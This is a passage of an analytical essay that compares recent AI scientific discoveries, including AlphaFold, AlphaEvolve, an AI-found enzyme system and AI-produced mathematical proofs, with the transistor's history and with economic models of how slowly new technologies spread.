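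If AI had made only the ideas and design ten times as fast, the 24 years would have shrunk to 19.5. But work on materials also involves deciding what to try next. Suppose that such thinking took up half of the 15 years of materials work and also went ten times as fast, and that better-chosen experiments made the other half twice as fast. The whole process would then have taken nine years, making it about 2.7 times as fast. Going ten times as fast would have meant finishing in 2.4 years, which is less than the four years lost to demand and priorities alone.

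Even nine years may be too cautious, because a good design can sometimes replace progress in manufacturing. Hoff and Mazor's simple processor needed about a tenth as many transistors as a conventional one. The number of transistors that fit on a chip was doubling every one to two years, so a conventional processor would have taken roughly another three to seven years to fit. An AI system might have found more such shortcuts. It might also have persuaded Bell Labs to support Teal's crystal growing sooner, since the technique he used dated from 1917.

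### Why factories and offices took decades to benefit

An invention does little for productivity until people use it. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But the economic historian David (1990) found that only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899. Electricity took roughly another two decades to light half of all homes and supply half of the mechanical power in factories.

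David's main explanation was that replacing a factory that still worked did not pay. Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run and its owner has already paid for it. A new electric one would cost $70,000 a year to run, plus $50,000 a year to repay the cost of building it, so the owner keeps the old factory. When the old factory wears out, a new steam-powered one would cost $150,000 a year in total and an electric one $120,000, so the owner switches. If factories last 40 years and an equal number wear out each year, electricity takes 20 years to reach half of them. These numbers are invented, but the delay is similar to the one David found.

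Early adopters also gained less than they could have. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the central shaft and belts, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Many did not give each machine its own motor until the 1920s, when the effect on productivity growth also appeared.

Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, roughly half the rate of the previous quarter-century, although microprocessors were on sale throughout. Growth then rose to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, a rate that raises output per hour by 34% in a decade rather than 16%.

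Ben-Ishai and colleagues credit information technology with a key role in the revival of productivity growth in the late 1990s. The revival began 24 years after the first microprocessor and 48 years after the first transistor, and it didn't last. By their figures, productivity growth was more than a percentage point lower in the decade before the pandemic than in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis. So the most important general purpose technology of its time produced about ten years of faster growth, with no sign of acceleration.

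Wladawsky-Berger (2019) describes a theory that divides this process into an investment phase and a harvesting phase. Companies first have to redesign how they work, invent new products and retrain staff, which takes longer the more transformative the technology is. Statistics can exaggerate the delay because they count the hours staff spend redesigning a process but mostly leave out the value of the new process until it raises sales.

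### When the next technology arrives too soon

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, built a model of economic growth around this delay. A new general purpose technology is useless on its own. It needs complementary inputs, as electric motors needed redesigned factories, and inputs made for the previous technology do not suit it, as *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth* explains. Each technology therefore goes through two phases:

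1. Companies keep producing with the old technology while some workers and money go into developing inputs for the new one. Output grows slowly or falls.
2. Once there are enough new inputs, companies switch, and growth begins in earnest.

The next technology then starts the cycle again. A follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, models industries adopting the technology one at a time, which produces a series of smaller two-phase cycles before a long period of growth. The paper applies this model to the spread of the transistor.

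In the model, a valuable invention can reduce output for a while, even if everyone responds sensibly. The model covers technologies that arrive far enough apart for the second phase to begin, so any conclusion about much faster arrivals is an inference.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new technology takes up 5% of the economy's output for ten years before it pays off. At the normal pace of 0.7 breakthroughs per decade, preparing for new technologies takes up 3.5% of output on average. At ten times that pace, seven technologies are in this phase at once and take up 35%. Countries could perhaps afford this for a few years in return for much faster growth later, but at 30 times the normal pace the cost would exceed the economy's entire output.

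Businesses would probably react before then. A company that expects something better within two years may wait for it, and by then expect something better still. Inventions would accumulate with few companies using them, and falling sales would leave inventors with less money to develop new ones.

Technologies that work together would avoid much of this cost. The internet needed computers and did not make them obsolete, and it could spread quickly because so many people already had one. In Carlaw and Lipsey's model, applied researchers use several general purpose technologies at the same time. A new one arrives every 35 years on average and takes 130 years to complete most of its spread, so between three and four are spreading at any moment, and the economy keeps growing. But if new ones arrived ten times as often and spread no faster, about 37 would be spreading at once.

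AI could also make the first phase cheaper. Much of the preparation is writing software, redesigning procedures and training people, and AI systems may be able to do or help with this work. If they cut the cost of preparation to a tenth, it would take up no larger a share of the economy at ten times the normal pace of breakthroughs than it does at the normal pace now.

### Will AI spread faster than electricity?

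In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into useful products, and from adoption, which is limited by how fast people and organisations change. They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous, because developers have to prove that a system is reliable in real use before anyone lets it do more. Ben-Ishai and colleagues, whose employer sells AI, also think the full benefits of a new technology take decades of further innovation and sustained effort.

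Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They pointed out that many people, including doctors and lawyers, already use chatbots at work without waiting for formal approval. Workers could not adopt electric motors on their own like this. AI also reaches customers through computers they already own, so David's explanation for the delay in factories applies less to offices.

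However, a company that uses a chatbot for the occasional letter is more like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the belts. David measured the share of factory power that motors supplied, which is close to the share of work done. Counting every company that uses AI at all, as some surveys do, is like counting a factory with a single electric motor as electrified. A fairer comparison would measure how much work AI does and whether companies have reorganised around it.

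Estimates of what AI could do are not evidence of adoption either. Ben-Ishai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks, and a forecast from the same source that it could raise world output by 7%. That forecast predates today's much more capable systems. If productivity normally grows by 1.25% a year, a 7% gain would equal five to six years of ordinary growth.

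Slow adoption would delay the evidence for the single-technology claim, perhaps until the middle of the century. It is less of an obstacle to a run of breakthroughs, because an inventor needs only a first customer. The makers of the first integrated circuits had the Apollo and Minuteman programmes, and Intel had Busicom. Slow adoption would hold back later inventions mainly where they depend on the experience and income from large sales, as the long fall in chip prices did.

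## Compare AI's discoveries so far with the yardstick

AI systems have already made discoveries, and by the autumn of 2026 AI companies were announcing new ones every few weeks. We can ask four questions to compare them with the transistor:

- Has anyone outside the company confirmed the result?
- How much did the AI contribute, and would the result have come years later without it?
- How widely do people use it?
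- Has it made further inventions cheaper?

Confirmation and contribution determine whether AI deserves credit for a discovery. Use and further inventions determine how big the discovery is, because they make a technology general purpose.

An early mistake shows why claimed discoveries need confirmation. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of Erdős's problems, had not known about.

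### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out. It also compares related proteins from many species, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves.

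The outside evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy is unusually strong. Every two years, entrants in a contest called CASP predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as experiments for roughly two-thirds of the proteins. Later comparisons with laboratory data showed that its predictions are often excellent, but some are wrong even when AlphaFold gives them very high confidence scores.

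People chose the problem and designed the system, and the training data came from half a century of experiments. But the predictions would have been out of reach without AI. DeepMind has published over 200 million, while experimenters add only about 15,000 structures a year to the main public archive. At that rate, experimenters would need more than 13,000 years to add 200 million, although a prediction isn't worth as much as a measurement.

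More than three million researchers have used AlphaFold, by DeepMind's count, but nearly all of them work in the life sciences. It has made one step in designing drugs and enzymes much cheaper, but other steps, such as clinical trials, are as slow as before. It therefore resembles the broad biological tools that Amodei describes. If 50 such tools equal one general purpose technology, as we roughly estimated earlier, AlphaFold would be a fiftieth of a transistor-scale breakthrough. It is probably better than the average tool, but not by enough to match the transistor.

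### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. A language model suggests changes to a program, another program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. It works only on problems where a computer can do the scoring.

One of AlphaEvolve's results was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (tables of numbers) in 48 multiplications, which also works when the numbers are complex. The school method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying it out, and other mathematicians soon found a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

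By contrast, only Google can confirm the industrial results. It said that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity, and that faster code cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip. According to DeepMind's technical report, ordinary chip-design software found the same simplification at a later stage, so AI did not bring that improvement forward by years.

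AlphaEvolve's 0.7% saving in computing is worth a lot of money at Google's scale. But the cost of computing on graphics processors has recently halved about every four years, which means it falls by 0.7% about every two weeks. AlphaEvolve would have to find an equally large saving every two weeks to double the normal rate of progress. It has also been used mostly inside Google, which began offering it to selected cloud customers in late 2025. It has improved existing technologies but has not yet created a new one.

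### An enzyme system that may not have been new to everyone

Anthropic's first result from its own biology laboratory came on 23 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 AI agents running on Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, which would have taken an expert weeks or months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a pattern resembling CRISPR, with a string of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein.

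The known enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. Anthropic named the system ART.

Anthropic's scientists gave the initial instructions and did all the experiments. Early tests suggest that researchers could program ART to target particular sequences, as they do with CRISPR, but nobody knows what it does in nature. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", though his remarks came through Anthropic. A Stanford team independently described a similar but distinct system.

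Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then disputed how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. He said the team had studied the system for four years without publishing, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. He asked whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly through his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists had no access to those inputs.

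Both accounts could be true. If Mestre's team did find the same system, the system is more likely to be real, but AI's contribution is less important because people found it first. It would still be impressive for agents to find in 21 hours what specialists had spent years studying, if they had no help from the specialists' notes.

Nobody has yet used ART for anything. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares it with natural enzymes that later transformed biology, including the one used in the standard method of copying DNA. The comparison fairly describes what might happen, but it includes only successes from a very large number of natural enzymes.

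### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether, according to the equations, a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of AI agents had proved that such a flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

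In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. It forms a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed is infinite, while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. According to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, OpenAI researchers put the cost of running the agents in the millions of dollars.

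The agents found the proof, but people chose the problem, gave the agents a related result that other agents had found, and had an AI tool pass useful ideas between groups. Mathematicians were also close to an answer. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone expected this Millennium Problem to be the next one solved. AI may therefore have produced the proof only a little sooner than mathematicians would have.

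As with the enzyme, credit was disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year, using AI tools from both OpenAI and Anthropic. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on their sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. When scientists do their research inside an AI company's products, outsiders can't easily tell how much the AI found on its own.

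### What a computer-checked proof confirms

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model at the time, to write a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a mathematical proof. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem.

The written proof can also differ from the one Lean checks. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that *x*³ – *x*² – *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least –1, and asked for a Lean version. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* – 1)(*x* + 1)². Astra used the correct factors, (*x* – 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted its version, although the written proof was still wrong.

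Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the written version needs four more derivatives of one function than it controls in another, while the Lean code needs five. The code therefore proves a weaker intermediate result in a different way. They do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But mathematicians also build on a proof's methods and intermediate results, and Lean has not checked the written versions of these.

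The Clay Institute requires publication and then at least two years of scrutiny before it considers awarding a prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it will not claim the money.

The proof has not yet made anything else cheaper. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof's 166 pages. Buckmaster expects a deeper understanding of the equations to lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift, but a proof that few people can follow doesn't provide that.

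### Hundreds of proofs at once

OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, all from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 372 groups of results that the company considered significant. An average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems, but the model's success rate could be higher or lower, because OpenAI left out lesser results and may have included wrong ones.

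The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Errors can cascade too, since a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. At least 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) therefore had problems, and there may be more because few people had read them. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found one so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away.

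Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors. Its independent advisory group of mathematicians has not endorsed the results.

On 26 October, OpenAI said it had solved three more famous problems, including the first half of another Millennium Problem. That half asks whether Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* criticises the company for keeping the 1,147-page written proof secret. On 10 November, five outside physicists said they were satisfied after checking that the statement proved in the Lean code matched the problem. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof.

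Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calling the proof a "very important milestone". He thought it unlikely to change how physicists work. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the obstacle was a shortage of skilled people, which AI can relieve. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the second half of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

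On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. Maynard was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct. Two Hindustan Times articles differ on how far outsiders have checked it. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it. But *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* says that nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the statement written in Lean, a proof-checking language, matches the Riemann hypothesis.

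That day, Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, a case that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not cover. Nobody outside their team had checked the claim, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

### A test with a fixed budget

Companies choose which successes to announce, so their announcements are little help in estimating how often AI fails. Epoch AI and Bloom designed a fairer test. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his list, looking for those that seemed hardest and most interesting. All 68 were open in August 2026, and a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof that passes a Lean check.

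GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. It solved five problems in total:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
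| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were very cheap, but nobody knew in advance which ones would succeed. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. That may still be less than a mathematician would cost, but Astra probably solved the easiest problems. Repeated attempts in the test solved none of the other 63.

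The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics, because a model might find a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this difficulty before August. This is rapid progress, but we can't compare the 17 directly with Astra's two, because OpenAI used a stronger model and the $300 limit did not apply.

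Some of these results have already helped produce others. According to Quanta Magazine, one AI solution was so influential that related techniques solved other important problems within a few days. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI makes a similar claim about its result in May, which disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. These are the best examples so far of an AI discovery making further discoveries easier, though all are in mathematics and computer science.

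AI's success in mathematics shows that it can do original work. But mathematics needs no experiments, so this success is much weaker evidence about the pace of discovery in materials science or medicine.

### What happens across science as a whole

AI's effect on science as a whole could differ from what its individual successes suggest. Hao and colleagues examined this in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), the source of the earlier figures on AI and the narrowing of research. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers used AI, then compared the scientists who wrote those that did with their colleagues.

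Scientists who used AI published more papers, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier. But the range of topics narrowed, and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. A likely reason is that AI works best on questions that already have plenty of data, so it draws researchers towards the same established subjects.

Ambitious scientists, or those in well-funded laboratories, may have adopted AI sooner, so the study doesn't prove that AI made anyone more productive. Much of the data also predates AI systems that can do research on their own. The 4.6% narrowing is small next to the threefold rise in papers, so if that rise is real, the total number of new directions could still have increased.

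The narrowing matters more for cascades because a breakthrough starts one when researchers take it in many different directions. Ten teams pursuing the same follow-up are less likely to start a cascade than ten teams pursuing different ones. If AI concentrates research on popular topics, the number of papers could rise quickly while the multiplication factor stays the same or falls.

### Was OpenAI's forecast right?

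Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI expected AI systems to be able to make small scientific discoveries by 2026 and major breakthroughs by 2028. OpenAI did not define "small" or "major".

The forecast for 2026 came true, so anyone who had dismissed it as hype was wrong about what AI could do. It was too cautious about mathematics, because a solution to a Millennium Problem is not a small discovery. In biology, an enzyme system with no known function is closer to the small discovery that was forecast.

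But OpenAI could reasonably say in 2028 that its forecast of major breakthroughs had come true even if none was on the scale of the transistor.

### Nobody knew what the transistor would become

Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor to the press on 30 June 1948. *The New York Times* reported it the next day on page 46, in a few paragraphs at the end of a column of radio news. The column described it as a replacement for vacuum tubes in radios, which was accurate but left out nearly everything that later made it important. The inventors won the Nobel Prize in 1956, and Jack Kilby won his in 2000, 42 years after he built the first integrated circuit.

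Nobody in 1948, including the reporters, could have confirmed that the transistor was a general purpose technology by examining it more closely. Its most important use depended on planar manufacturing, which did not exist yet.

People can also overrate a new discovery, so early fame is a poor sign of eventual importance. In 1986, two physicists found a superconductor that worked at a higher temperature than any before it, and they won the Nobel Prize the next year. A similar material soon produced one of the jumps on AI Impacts' list. Almost 40 years later, these superconductors have only specialised uses, partly because they are brittle and hard to make into wire.

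The actions of other companies were a better sign. By April 1952, about 40 had each risked $25,000 of their own money on a licence from Bell Labs to make transistors, when the device had hardly any customers. Hearing-aid makers began using transistors soon afterwards because they made batteries last much longer, even though early transistors cost more than tubes. Hearing aids had little in common with telephone exchanges or missiles, so by the mid-1950s it was already clear that the transistor was useful in unrelated industries.

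We can look for the same signs in AI's discoveries. For ART, the most informative sign would be another laboratory using it to edit a gene, followed by companies paying for a licence. For AlphaEvolve, it would be savings that other firms have measured themselves, in products unrelated to computing. New mathematics would have to lead to something engineers use, such as a faster algorithm or a better model of turbulence. AlphaFold is about as old now as the transistor was in late 1953 and has far more users than the transistor had then, so the signs to look for are use outside the life sciences and inventions that would have been impossible without it.

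A falling price is another sign, but only if the price keeps falling as production grows. Transistors were expensive at first and improved for decades, while many promising inventions get cheaper for a few years and then stop. Five years of price data could probably rule out some candidates, but not confirm one.
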